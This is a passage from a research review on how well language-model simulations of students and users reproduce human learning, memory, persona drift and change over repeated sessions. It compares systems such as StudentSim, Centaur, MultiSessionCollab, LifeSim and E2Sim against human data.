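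Yang and colleagues chose the measure because they wanted simulated students that could train a tutor. They used the pooled chess simulator to reward an AI tutor during training. Competitive players then rated the tutor's explanations and found no misleading error in 90.5% of them, compared with 75.7% before this training and 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. But StudentSim's reward had two extra parts, one of which penalised false statements about the board, so the improvement can't be attributed to the simulated student alone. The raters also judged only the explanations, not whether anyone's chess improved.

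A StudentSim student's skill is fixed after training. Guidance changes its answer to the current problem but not its skill on the next one. Yang and colleagues leave learning, retention and forgetting over many interactions to future work.

Learner2Skill, described in *From Learner Behavior to Reusable Skills for Effective and Efficient Learner Simulation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), updates its simulated student. It keeps a compact file on each learner that any language model can use to simulate that learner. One part estimates the learner's mastery of each concept as a number from 0 to 1. The other describes habits, such as a typical error on a certain kind of problem or a tendency to stop halfway. The program adds a habit only after several real answers support it. When the learner answers new questions, a separate statistical model re-estimates mastery and the program revises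 the habits.

Chen and colleagues tested Learner2Skill on 52,566 maths and physics answers from 2,000 learners, about 26 each, in chronological order. They built its files from earlier answers and used them to predict later ones. When the methods used the same language model, Learner2Skill did best on five of six measures, which covered how learners worked as well as whether they were right. Unlike knowledge tracing, Learner2Skill doesn't require a skill to persist once a learner has acquired it, so its files could in principle track a decline.

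But the simulator always had the real learner's earlier answers, just as the trust model received fresh ratings from each person. Either could drift once it had to rely on its own simulated responses.

### Long tasks in one sitting

*To Align Long, Plan Short* (Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates students who act for longer without correction. They use two educational programs, a physics game about tug-of-war with up to 185 actions and a pharmacy simulation with up to 61. A language model that picks one action at a time tends to drift away from the type of student it is meant to simulate. The paper's system, ALPS, therefore uses one component to plan a stretch of behaviour, such as how many tests to run before moving on, and another to carry it out.

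Each simulated student has one of six behaviour profiles in the game or one of five in the pharmacy. The researchers took the game's profiles from earlier work and derived the pharmacy's by grouping real students who behaved alike. The profile never changes, but the planner receives a summary of what the student has done so far, so behaviour can shift during the task.

Radmehr and colleagues compared the simulated students with 109 real players and 94 real pharmacy students whose records they had kept aside. They measured how many simulated students behaved like a real one and how many real students had a simulated counterpart. ALPS did consistently better than a method that chose one action at a time. With only three real examples per profile, its students still looked about as realistic, but they covered less of the variety among real people. The people left out may matter most in a test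 of over-reliance, because unusual users are easy to miss and may be the most likely to be harmed.

This is the most direct comparison of whole simulated and human sequences among the four systems. But the sequences are "long" in that they contain many actions in one task, not many sessions, and ALPS models how students behave rather than what they have learned.

| Simulator | State it keeps | What changes the state | Check on held-out human records | Place on the E0 to E4 scale |
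|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnerAgent | Notes, past answers, scores | Each week's study and each exam | None | E2 at most, and strictly E0, since nothing lists what a learner doesn't know |
| StudentSim | Model weights trained on one person | Nothing after training | Yes, on single answers | Nearest to E1, though it learned its fixed state from human data |
| Learner2Skill | Mastery of each concept, and habits | Each new answer from the real learner | Yes, on later answers | Closest to E4, but it relies on real answers to stay on course |
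| ALPS | A behaviour profile and a summary of actions | The summary grows; the profile is fixed | Yes, on whole tasks | Nearest to E1, though its profiles come from human data |

### Taking the help away

None of the four studies includes an AI assistant that the student relies on and then loses. LearnerAgent has a teacher and StudentSim has a tutor, but none of the studies compared simulated students who had practised with an AI with others who had practised alone. Yuan and colleagues point out that a realistic student may rely on support and perform worse once it is removed.

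The Turkish school trial would make a good test because pupils with GPT Base did better than the textbook group in practice but worse in the closed-book exam. The designs of the four simulators suggest how they would respond to the same lessons.

StudentSim's students would probably do better during practice, since they follow guidance readily. But neither they nor the students in ALPS gain or lose skill, so both systems would probably show no gap in the exam. In LearnerAgent, the answers that pupils copied from the chatbot would go into their notes, and they would have those notes in the exam. Learner2Skill would count copied answers as evidence of mastery unless somebody marked them, as knowledge tracing mistakenly does. In LearnerAgent and Learner2Skill, the AI group might well score higher in the exam, the opposite of what happened to the real pupils.

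These are predictions from how the systems work, and the test would take few resources to run. Since late 2022, some of the homework answers in any school's files have probably come from a chatbot, so a model fitted to those files will overestimate the maths ability of pupils who copy. To repair a simulator that failed the test, developers would need records that mark which answers had AI help, along with later scores from the same people working alone.

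Such scores are scarce even in research on AI tutors. Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on tutoring with language models, of which 34 measured any later outcome for the learner or the task. There was much less evidence on whether learning lasted or carried over to new problems. Fourteen of the papers used simulated students, which Adak and colleagues think need testing against real behaviour before anyone trains a tutor on them.

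## Tests of memory and change over time in language-model personas

Education researchers test simulated students on particular subjects, such as maths or chess. Other researchers have asked more generally whether a person simulated by a language model changes as real people do over several days or dozens of messages.

Suppose a developer describes the simulated insurance analyst as hurried and careless about checking, but by week eight she checks every figure. She may have started checking because the assistant made an expensive mistake in week five, which would be realistic. Or the language model may have returned to its usual careful behavior as the conversation got longer, in which case the developer would be wrong to attribute the change to the assistant. If she is still careless in week eight, that is realistic only if nothing happened that would have changed a real analyst.

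Most tests of personas reward staying in character, so a simulated user that never changed would score perfectly. To distinguish drift from a justified change, a developer can run the same persona twice for the same number of messages and include a serious mistake in only one run. Drift should affect both runs about equally, so any difference between them is mostly a reaction to the mistake.

### Ups and downs over six workdays

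*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) simulated 300 employees with personality traits sampled from published norms. One language model wrote an account of each employee's six workdays, based on randomly generated daily circumstances. Then 36 models read the same accounts and rated each employee's state at the end of each day: how engaged and creative they felt, how much they trusted their team and how safe they felt speaking up. Thirty-four of the models gave complete data.

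The models reproduced general facts about people fairly well. Links between personality and average ratings, such as conscientious people being more engaged, went in the right direction 84.3% of the time. For 26 of the 34 models, the split between stable differences among people and day-to-day variation within each person also matched human norms. But the models' within-person correlations were too weak, at about 0.05 compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in published studies of people.

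A within-person correlation measures whether two things rise and fall together for the same person, relative to that person's own averages. It can even have the opposite sign from the correlation between people, as in this invented example:

| | Errors seen in weeks 1, 2 and 3 | Trust out of 10 in weeks 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional user | 0, 1, 2 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Heavy user | 4, 5, 6 | 9, 8, 7 |

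Each person loses a point of trust with every extra error. But the heavy user sees more errors and also trusts the assistant more, so comparing the two people would suggest that errors raise trust. A developer needs the relationship between errors and trust within each person to forecast how either will respond when the assistant gets worse.

The size of the correlation matters as well as its sign. Suppose the assistant's errors in one week are one standard deviation above an analyst's usual level. The best straight-line forecast puts her trust half a standard deviation below her own average if the within-person correlation is −0.5, but only 0.05 standard deviations below it if the correlation is −0.05. With a correlation that weak, a simulated analyst's trust could still vary from week to week, but the assistant's errors would explain almost none of the variation.

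Using a larger model didn't help, and the closest match to people's day-to-day variability came from a mid-size model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. Changing the prompt didn't strengthen the correlations either. Random noise in the ratings can't explain the weak correlations, because ratings hardly changed when a model read the same account again.

The accounts might explain this result, since one model wrote them all and every other model read the same ones. If they barely conveyed how a bad day differed from an ordinary one, no reader could have detected the link. Asking people to rate some of the accounts would help settle this. Until then, the result is better evidence against the whole procedure than against the 34 models that did the rating.

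Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model can simulate changes in skill. Engagement and trust in a team fluctuate around a person's usual level within a week, whereas learning and deskilling change that level, often over months. Vaid and Whillans also say that six days are too few to estimate how much of one day's state carries over to the next. A transition rule for repeated sessions depends on that quantity.

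### Remembering too much

An analyst who learned a method from the assistant in March may have forgotten half of it by May, but a language model with the March transcript in its prompt can still quote it word for word. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference by giving ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. The tasks included repeating lists of digits, recognising words seen earlier, retelling a short story, and answering questions about a map after it had disappeared.

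With an ordinary prompt, the models remembered almost everything. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model managed lists of up to 20. The researchers then tried three ways of making the models more forgetful:

- telling the model to act as a human participant in a psychology experiment
- also reminding it that people have limited memory and make mistakes
- making it write up to four short notes on the material and then answer from the notes alone

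Each method's score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the spread of the models' results matched the spread of people's. On digit lists, telling the models to act human made no difference for any model, and the reminder about memory helped a few. The four-note limit worked best overall. It raised digit-list scores by as much as 0.61, but its effect on scores for questions about a text ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.29 for a small Llama model.

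GPT-5.4's results on digit lists became more humanlike when it was shown five people's full results on the same task, but showing it five people's results on word recognition hardly helped. A developer therefore can't assume that records of how people forget one kind of material will help a simulator reproduce how they forget another.

Models could also get a realistic number of lists wrong while making unrealistic mistakes.

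| | People | Models reminded of human memory limits | Models limited to four notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical unrealistic error | – | One or two wrong digits in an otherwise correct list | The list stops too early |
| After one wrong digit, chance that the next is also wrong | 71% | 56% | 94% |

When the reminded models got a list wrong, their answer still had the right number of digits 87% of the time, compared with 55% for people. Such differences matter for testing an assistant. A user who has forgotten the last three steps of a calculation will probably ask how to finish it, and the assistant would need to explain those steps. A user who misremembers one step in the middle may carry on and trust the result, so the assistant would need to spot the mistake.

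The researchers also tested whether more forgetful models were better at predicting which texts people would remember. They wrote ten fictional biographies in four versions each, some with harder words, repeated facts or irrelevant details. 100 people each read one version and answered questions from memory. With the four-note limit, the small Llama model predicted which of two texts people would remember better about 65% of the time, compared with about 47% without the limit. Guessing would give 50%. This was the best result among the nine models, and the gains were inconsistent across the others. But each version had only two or three readers on average, so the human ranking was noisy and even a perfect simulator would have scored below 100%.

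A simulator needs human-like forgetting to represent loss of skill. If a simulated analyst can reread the forecast she worked through in week one, she will pass an unaided test in week eight no matter how much work she has handed over to the AI.

The four-note limit isn't enough to solve this. It restricts what she carries over from the conversation, but the underlying model can still forecast, just as the simulated novices still solved problems too easily. The notes also don't fade, so she would remember as much after a month as after an hour. The human records can't be used to set a rate of fading, because each person did all the tasks within an hour. Realistic recall of digit lists wouldn't establish that a simulator loses skills at a realistic speed either, because people can forget a phone number in a minute and still do long division years later.

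### Drifting out of character

Two studies by overlapping teams measured drift in simulated school pupils with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The teams chose ADHD because psychologists have standard questionnaires with which the person and an observer can each rate the symptoms.

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, analysed 3,952 conversations in which a persona spoke nine times. When simulated pupils with severe symptoms chatted freely to a friend about school, their questionnaire answers stayed almost the same throughout, but language-model observers' ratings of the symptoms visible in their messages fell by 4.0 points on a 36-point scale. These observers had agreed closely with five psychologists on a sample of 20 texts.

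The fall shrank by 97% when the friend's messages followed a script that kept returning to lessons, group work and homework. This suggests that the free conversations had partly moved on to subjects where the symptoms didn't show, which Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues accept as a possible explanation. A real pupil might also mention distraction less as a chat goes on, but neither study compared the personas with real pupils.

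Still, a developer shouldn't rely on a persona's description of itself. A simulated analyst might keep saying that she never checks the assistant's figures when she in fact checks all of them. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also warn that a simulated pupil can become more focused and organised during a conversation without learning anything. A developer testing a tutor could easily mistake this change for learning.

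Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 longer conversations, with 14 messages from each side, and tried to stop the drift. Observers rated symptoms on a 54-point scale at seven points in each conversation. These are the results for the control and three of the five corrections:

| Correction | Average score at first check | Average score at last check | Reduction in the rate of decline |
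|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder to stay in character | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Repeating the full description | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Instruction aimed at the behaviour that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The reductions apply from the second check onwards, when the corrections could begin to take effect. None of the methods stopped the decline. Correcting a persona only after it had drifted, by repeating its description or giving it a reminder, worked no better overall than correcting it on a fixed schedule.

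The most effective correction used a separate model to compare each behaviour with its level at the first check and tell the persona how to return to that level. In a test of repeated use, this could also undo changes that should be kept. If a simulated analyst had become more careful because the assistant made a serious mistake, the method would tell her to go back to being less careful. A developer could instead correct her towards the state that the transition rule gives for that week. This would remove drift and keep changes that had a reason, but only if the developer already had a sound rule.

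### Knowing the date

A simpler idea is to tell the persona how much time has passed. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested something similar with digital twins, which are language models that use a real person's earlier answers to answer new questions as that person. Their data came from a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

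The researchers added the survey date, a description of the pandemic at that time, or recent events to the prompt, but accuracy barely changed. Gemma 4's accuracy, for example, stayed between 78.4% and 78.8% across all versions. In follow-up questions, the models usually identified the dates and events, which showed that they had processed the added information.

This doesn't quite show that the twins ignored time, because knowing the date couldn't have improved the predictions much if people's own answers changed little during the pandemic. But the twins also differed less from one another than people do, and they were worse at predicting how people differ on a given question than at predicting the overall pattern of one person's answers. Writing "it is now week eight" in a prompt is therefore unlikely to produce the right changes in a particular analyst. The date gives the simulator dₜ,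 the time since the last session, but no rule for how that time affects her.

### Centaur and the next choice

Developers can train a model on what people did instead of describing people in a prompt. Binz, Akata and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 model on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They called the resulting model Centaur, but it has no connection with centaur evaluations.

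Many of the experiments involved learning, such as "bandit" tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between slot machines and gradually find out which pays more. The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and had Centaur predict each of their choices from everything that person had done up to that point. On average, its predictions were about as good as giving a 64% probability to the choice the person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models psychologists had designed for the particular tasks.

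Centaur beat those specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well on some tasks it had not been trained on, including a version of a familiar game with a new story and another with an extra slot machine. A later model, *Cross-Centaur* (2026), is better than Centaur at predicting a person's choices in one task from their choices in a different task.

These are strong results for predicting a person's next choice, but a simulated user has no real person's earlier choices to work from. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* with a model that always repeats the last choice. Suppose someone picks machine A 55 times and then, after A stops paying, picks machine B 45 times. Predicting "the same as last time" is wrong only once in 99 predictions. But if the model starts with A and follows its own choices, it keeps picking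 A even after A stops paying.

### Running Centaur on its own choices

Both teams therefore also let Centaur play whole games, feeding its own choices and their results back into the prompt. They reached different conclusions.

| Task | Binz and colleagues | Namazova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon task: two slot machines, with one or six free choices | Average reward close to people's (54.12 and 52.78), with similar exploration | Unlike people, no clear effect of having more choices left, and no similar improvement during a game |
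| Two-step task: one choice leads to another | The same mix of learning strategies as people | Not tested |
| Reversal learning: the better machine becomes the worse one halfway | Not tested | Weak switching, and none at all in some runs |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test: the sorting rule changes without warning | Not tested | Far more errors than people |

The horizon task is the only one that both teams simulated. The average rewards are weaker evidence of a match than they appear, because Binz and colleagues counted any difference under 3 points as equivalent, and 3 points is about one standard deviation among people. An average over a whole game also can't show whether the player improved during it. Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur made the better choice at each stage and found that this didn't follow the human curve. The results on exploration are harder to reconcile,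 since one team found human-like exploration and the other found no sign that Centaur explored more when it had longer to benefit from what it learned.

The reversal test has its own weakness, because it includes no new human data. Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with an artificial learner, a standard equation that updates the value of each machine after every result. But earlier experiments had found that people switch within several choices, so a run that never switches is clearly wrong. Llama without the extra training switched more like the artificial learner than Centaur did, though it was worse at predicting that learner's next choice. Training on human choices had improved prediction but made behaviour over the whole game less realistic.

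One possible reason is that Centaur relies heavily on patterns in the choices it has just seen. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the task instructions from four experiments, or replaced them with an order to always press J. Centaur then predicted people's choices less well but still beat the specialised models on all four. On two tasks, it beat them when it saw only the list of earlier choices, with no description of the options. People's choices contain patterns that help with prediction, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. When Centaur plays alone, it can use only the patterns in its own choices, so an early run of repeats could easily continue.

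An independent test with a longer task had similar results. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with Centaur and four general-purpose models in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, players chose one of six potions, guessed its recipe and saw whether it had worked. People gradually explored and learned more recipes, each in their own way, although nobody paid them extra for it. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model were much alike.

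Asking the models to reason first, or to act as the university students who had taken part, helped only a little. Simulated users with this habit might find one feature of an assistant that works and never try another, so a developer would underestimate how much people learn about the tool.

The nearest thing to a reply from Centaur's developers is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, by Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (September 2026). The team includes several people who built Centaur and one of Namazova's co-authors. They accept that Centaur differs from people in places but argue that it can still help researchers find theories. In their study, an automated system proposed theories of how people choose between two products, tested them on Centaur and rewrote whichever did worse. The best theory predicted people's choices in ten experiments with an average squared error of 0.021,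 compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two textbook theories the system started from. Theories that the same system developed using those human experiments had an error of 0.018.

This is good evidence that an imperfect simulator can be useful for comparing theories, because it only has to be accurate about the behaviour on which the theories disagree. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) goes further, describing data from Centaur as "often difficult to distinguish from human behavior", but it also calls for continual checks against new human data.

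Neither paper answers the objection about learning. Jagadish and colleagues point out that their participants never found out whether a choice was right and that each choice was independent of the one before, so the problems Namazova and colleagues found could not arise. Those problems could arise with the insurance analyst, because she sees how accurate her forecasts were and what she hands over this Monday depends on what happened last Monday.

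## Benchmarks in which a simulated user returns for several sessions

An assistant that works with the same analyst every Monday could learn that she likes short answers and stop giving her long ones. In 2026, several teams published benchmarks or simulators for this kind of long-term assistance, and in most of them a simulated user returns for several sessions. These may not be enough for the insurance firm's developer, because a benchmark can test whether an assistant learns about its user without simulating how the assistant changes that user.

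If mₜ is what the assistant remembers about the user at the start of session t, most of these benchmarks have this form:

Yₜ = fᵢ(K, L, s, mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = h(mₜ, xₜ)

After each session, the rule h updates the assistant's memory with what happened, xₜ. The user state s has no subscript because it stays the same, so only the assistant can change.

### MultiSessionCollab

*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants learn a user's preferences over 20 sessions. Each of the 100 simulated users has a short persona and three randomly assigned preferences about how the assistant should answer. One user might want at most three sentences, an example with every explanation and a suggested next step at the end.

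The users bring problems from five existing datasets: MATH-500 and MATH-Hard (mathematics), LogiQA (logic), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Llama 3.3 70B plays every user. A session goes like this:

1. The user describes a new problem vaguely. The assistant can't see the full problem.
2. The assistant asks questions and explains, for up to ten exchanges.
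3. The user keeps a draft answer, which starts as "I don't know". If a reply breaks any of the three preferences, the user complains and leaves the draft unchanged, however useful the reply was.
4. Afterwards, the assistant writes notes on the user's preferences, which it receives at the start of the next session.

Mehri and colleagues measure how the assistant's notes affect the correctness of the final draft, how often the user complains, and the length of the conversation, rather than testing what the assistant remembers. With Llama 3.3 70B also serving as the assistant, notes raised the share of correct answers from 41.8% to 46.4% and cut complaints from 2.98 to 1.96 per session. The reduction in complaints grew fastest over the first five sessions.

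The simulated user's prompt contains the problem, the persona, the three preferences and some general instructions, but nothing about earlier sessions. The user therefore treats each of the 20 sessions as its first with the assistant. Its preferences are "NON-NEGOTIABLE", and its knowledge, skill and trust never change. Mehri and colleagues treat the final draft as what the user has learned, but the draft in the next session starts at "I don't know" again. They suggest that later work could let the preferences evolve.

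On the medical questions, an assistant without memory led users to the right answer 80% of the time when they had no preferences and 46% of the time when they had three. The rule about ignoring badly presented answers probably accounts for some of that drop, though part of it may come from the difficulty of explaining a diagnosis in three sentences. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that real people may learn something from an answer in the wrong format, but they chose the strict rule so that the scores would depend more directly on preferences.

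### Nineteen people and three tasks

Mehri and colleagues also tried their assistant on 19 volunteers with backgrounds in computer science or electrical engineering. Each volunteer did four series of three tasks. Two series were all coding, and two mixed writing, maths and coding. In each pair, the assistant had memory in only one series. All 12 tasks took about an hour and a half, so the study tested whether the assistant could carry preferences from task to task, but it didn't test what happens when people return after days or weeks. The volunteers had to adopt preferences the researchers gave them, though they could add their own.

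After each task, they rated the assistant from 1 to 5.

| Series | Confidence, first task / third task | Satisfaction, first task / third task |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with memory | 2.74 / 3.74 | 3.42 / 3.89 |
| Coding, without memory | 3.05 / 1.53 | 3.79 / 2.63 |
| Mixed, with memory | 3.00 / 4.21 | 3.63 / 4.26 |
| Mixed, without memory | 2.74 / 1.37 | 3.37 / 2.53 |

"Confidence" here means confidence that the assistant would remember preferences and keep getting better at collaborating. People rightly lost it when the assistant had no memory, a small example of trust becoming calibrated after only three tasks. The simulated user has no variable that could fall in the same way, so it corrects an assistant without memory as willingly in the twentieth session as in the first.

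The human results support the benchmark's main finding that memory makes these assistants better to work with. They also show a problem with counting shorter conversations as better ones. In the mixed series without memory, conversations shortened from an average of 8.7 turns to 7.1 while satisfaction fell. The third task may have needed less discussion, or people may have given up correcting the assistant. A score for the finished work would help distinguish these explanations, but the published results for the volunteers don't include one.

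### LifeSim

Duan, Huang and Wei (2026), in *LifeSim*, gave the simulated user a life outside the conversation. They used the belief-desire-intention model, which the philosopher Michael Bratman set out in 1987 to explain how people decide what to do. In LifeSim, its three parts work as follows:

- Beliefs combine a fixed profile (age, personality, lasting preferences and so on) with guesses about what might be happening to the user, given the time, place, weather and recent events.
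- Desires are nine possible requests, which the program retrieves from about 113,000 pairs of events and requests.
- The intention is the one request the user goes on to make. A language model ranks the nine by how likely they are, and the program draws one at random. If all nine are possible, it picks the first 63% of the time and the second 23%.

The benchmark has 120 simulated users with ten events each, for a total of 1,200 scenarios in areas such as diet, travel and childcare. In one scenario, a user slips on a wet path at the zoo, twists his ankle and asks for a recovery plan that involves little walking.

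Within a conversation, this user is less patient than the one in MultiSessionCollab. It remembers useful advice, reacts badly when the assistant repeats itself, has a changing emotional state and can decide to leave. None of this affects later events in its life, because the program that writes those events uses the profile, the places the user goes and earlier events, but not the assistant's replies. Even if the assistant gave the man with the twisted ankle terrible advice, his next event would be the same.

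He would also be just as likely to ask for help again. At each possible moment, the chance of a new event depends only on ΔT, the time since the last one:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−ΔT))

The probability that the user returns is always at least one half and rises with time. A user who left frustrated is therefore as likely to return as one who left satisfied.

For the long-term part of the test, Duan and colleagues generated the earlier conversations with one model as the user and another as the assistant. They then gave this history to each assistant they were testing and scored the assistant on the last scenario. As the history grew, the assistants met explicit requests about equally well but got worse at meeting unstated wishes. This is a reasonable test of whether an assistant can use a long record, but it can't measure the assistant's effect on the person, because the assistant takes no part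 in the earlier conversations.

LifeSim takes its places and times from a year of people's check-ins in New York and Tokyo, and its requests from real chat logs. Three people rated a sample of its conversations, and their average scores were above 90 out of 100 for both naturalness and fit with the user's profile. But a conversation can seem natural even if the simulated user doesn't change as a real person would. The paper's example of a life history pairs the profile of a woman aged 18 to 35 with events from the life of a middle-aged man. This may be a mistake in preparing the example, but ratings of single conversations would not reveal this kind of inconsistency.

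### Ask Now, Use Later

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the logic-puzzle experiments, went further in *Ask Now, Use Later* and removed the lasting preferences from the simulated user. Their benchmark, ATRBench, tests whether an assistant asks about things it will need to know later. Suppose a user avoids crowded or loud events but never mentions it. Unless the assistant asks about this during an earlier task, it may accept an invitation to a crowded party when the user is offline and can't object.

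The benchmark has 20 personas with 284 hidden rules like this one. The model that plays the user knows the persona and the current task but has "no inner long-term preferences". Separate programs check each message from the assistant. If the message contains a question that matches a hidden rule, they insert a prepared answer into the user's reply. If it asks about a preference that matches none of the rules, the user replies that it has no strong preference.

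Without help, eight assistants handled 15% to 24% of the later tasks correctly. They handled 83% to 97% correctly when the researchers told them the relevant rule, so the tasks were feasible and the assistants had lacked the information. The gap between these results shrank by at most 15.5% when the researchers encouraged the assistants to ask questions. When the researchers required one question about a lasting preference in every session, seven of the eight assistants asked regularly, but at most about one question in ten matched a hidden rule.

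Wu and colleagues explain that inserting prepared answers standardises what the user discloses but leaves out how people differ in answering questions, volunteering information and changing their minds. Each user has between 22 and 38 sessions in which the assistant can ask questions, and the simulated user never gets irritated, answering the last question as readily as the first. The researchers count the questions but deduct nothing for them from the main score. Training an assistant on that score alone would encourage it to ask people too many questions, a risk that Wu and colleagues also raise.

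### E2Sim

The simulated people who change most are in *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026), released in November. Its ten characters, including a PhD student and staff at a lending company and a hospital, live through 60 days of six time slots each. Their background, personality, habits and long-term aspiration stay fixed, while their goals, plans, interests, relationships and knowledge of events can change. Each character learns a fact only when it becomes visible to them. If an experiment fails, the student changes her plans that day, but her supervisor can react only after hearing about it.

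Gong and colleagues found that characters simulated by language models tended to choose actions that succeeded, even when told to consider setbacks, and finished long projects unrealistically fast. E2Sim therefore generates several possible courses of action, with outcomes from good to bad, and picks one at random. Another model then judges how much of it happens. Without the random pick, the share of actions that didn't go as stated fell from 49% to 19%.

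The characters change, but not always when or how they should. In a language model's evaluation of the 60 days, the characters failed to adapt in 27% of the cases where events strongly called for it. In 54% of the cases where an event could have prompted a change, something unrelated also changed without justification. The insurance analyst would show the first fault if she carried on as before after an expensive mistake, and the second if the mistake made her lose interest in music. The second fault is hard to distinguish from persona drift.

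Believability ratings are a poor guide to whether a simulated user keeps developing over time. Gong and colleagues compared E2Sim with four simpler ways of prompting a model to write the same 60 days. In the simpler versions, 61% to 74% of the behaviour that the evaluator assessed was nearly a repeat of something earlier, compared with 22% in E2Sim. Yet all five versions scored exactly 9 out of 10 on a separate believability scale. That evaluator lacked full character profiles, but a simulated user could evidently seem believable even after its life had stopped developing.

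E2Sim has no assistant for the characters to use, so it doesn't represent trust in AI or reliance on it. A simulated analyst could learn the fact that her forecast was wrong, but no rule would reduce her skill at forecasting if she stopped doing it. Characters' habits are fixed, so they couldn't develop a habit of handing over work. Gong and colleagues ran each version once and state that their scores measure coherence within the simulated world, not resemblance to real people.

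### What the users carry forward

| | MultiSessionCollab | LifeSim | Ask Now, Use Later | E2Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Fixed, three per user | Fixed | Fixed, and stored outside the simulated user | Interests change; habits are fixed |
| Knowledge | Starts again each session | Life events accumulate, unaffected by the assistant | Starts again each session | Changes as characters observe events |
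| Skill | Not represented | Not represented | Not represented | Not represented |
| Trust in the assistant | Not represented | Not represented; emotion varies within a conversation | Not represented | No assistant |
| Reliance | Fixed: the draft comes from the assistant's replies | Can leave a conversation, but returns regardless | Fixed: the assistant acts alone in the later tasks | No assistant |
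| Source of the rules | Written by hand, drawing on psychology | Written by hand; places, times and requests from human data | Written by hand; a model generated the preferences | Written by hand |

None of the four has a transition rule fitted to records of people over time, so none reaches E4 on Yuan and colleagues' scale. E2Sim's structure is the closest to suitable because it already keeps a changing state for each person. Adding skill and trust to that state would be fairly easy, but finding out how fast they should change would be harder.

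### A user who always comes back

Simulated users are already too easy to please in a single session. Zhou and colleagues compared 451 people with 31 simulators and found that the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns as a customer, compared with 15% for people.

The simulators were also too positive when rating the conversations afterwards. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants, and it gave the agent higher marks than they did for seeming human and for whether the customer would use it again. Its average on the second question was 0.83 points above theirs, on a scale with at most five options. Of the study's measures, that question comes closest to predicting whether someone will return.

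A stronger model doesn't reliably fix this. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models did not consistently behave more like people, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than GPT-5 on resemblance to people (74.7 against 72.4 out of 100). Zhou and colleagues also wrote a persona prompt based on the faults they had found. In a small trial with GPT-5 mini, the prompt made some behaviours more realistic but lowered the overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to test them.

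A benchmark whose simulated user is patient and always returns could miss real people losing trust or giving up over repeated sessions. This is an inference from how the simulators work, since none of these studies followed real users until they left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analyst's forecasts score 60 when she works alone. One assistant questions her at length for the first three weeks, when her forecasts score 50, and then uses her answers so well that her forecasts score 90 for the next five. Another asks nothing, and her forecasts score 70 every week.

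| Average score over eight weeks | Everyone returns | A fifth of the first assistant's users give up after each of the first three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that asks many questions | 75 | 67 |
| Assistant that asks none | 70 | 70 |

If the simulated user always came back, the developer would choose the assistant that asks many questions. But about half of real analysts would have gone back to working alone by the time the benefits began. The average among those who stayed would still look excellent.

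Simulated users that don't change can also make an assistant look worse. Real people may lower their standards, learn to ask for what they want in the first message, or read a long answer when they would have preferred a short one. The simulated user in MultiSessionCollab does none of these things, so the benchmark may exaggerate how much worse off people are with an assistant that has no memory.

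### Why a fixed user is a sound control

A user who never changes is an advantage when testing an assistant's memory. If the analyst's Monday sessions get shorter over two months, the assistant may have learned what she wants, or she may have learned how to ask for it, and we can't tell which from the session lengths. A fixed simulated user can't learn, so changes in the user can't explain the shorter sessions. Mehri and colleagues also compared assistants with and without memory at each session number, which removes most of the effect of differences in problem difficulty. In ATRBench, every assistant that asks about a given rule gets the same answer, so a difference between two assistants is unlikely to come from one having met a more talkative user.

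These benchmarks weren't designed to detect deskilling, so it would be unfair to fault them for missing it. But readers may infer too much from phrases such as "long-term collaboration", which appears in the title of Mehri and colleagues' paper. A good score after 20 sessions is evidence that the assistant has learned the user's preferences, but it doesn't show whether the user can now do more or less without the assistant, because the simulated user has no abilities that could change.

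Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents on simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The insurance firm could similarly use fixed users to rule out memory systems that forget what they were told. But for the human check, it would need the same analysts to come back for later sessions, because testing new people for one session each would again leave out everything that changes between sessions. It would also have to count the analysts who don't come back.

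## Estimating long-term effects from simulations and a few real participants

Bringing the same analysts back every Monday for two months is expensive, so the insurance firm may be able to afford only 100. It could add thousands of simulated analysts for much less. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark of simulated users in maths tutoring and document writing, reports that simulated evaluation costs less than 3% as much as human evaluation. The simulated analysts will be wrong in some ways, but the firm can learn from them if it uses the real analysts to measure the errors.

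### Substituting or correcting

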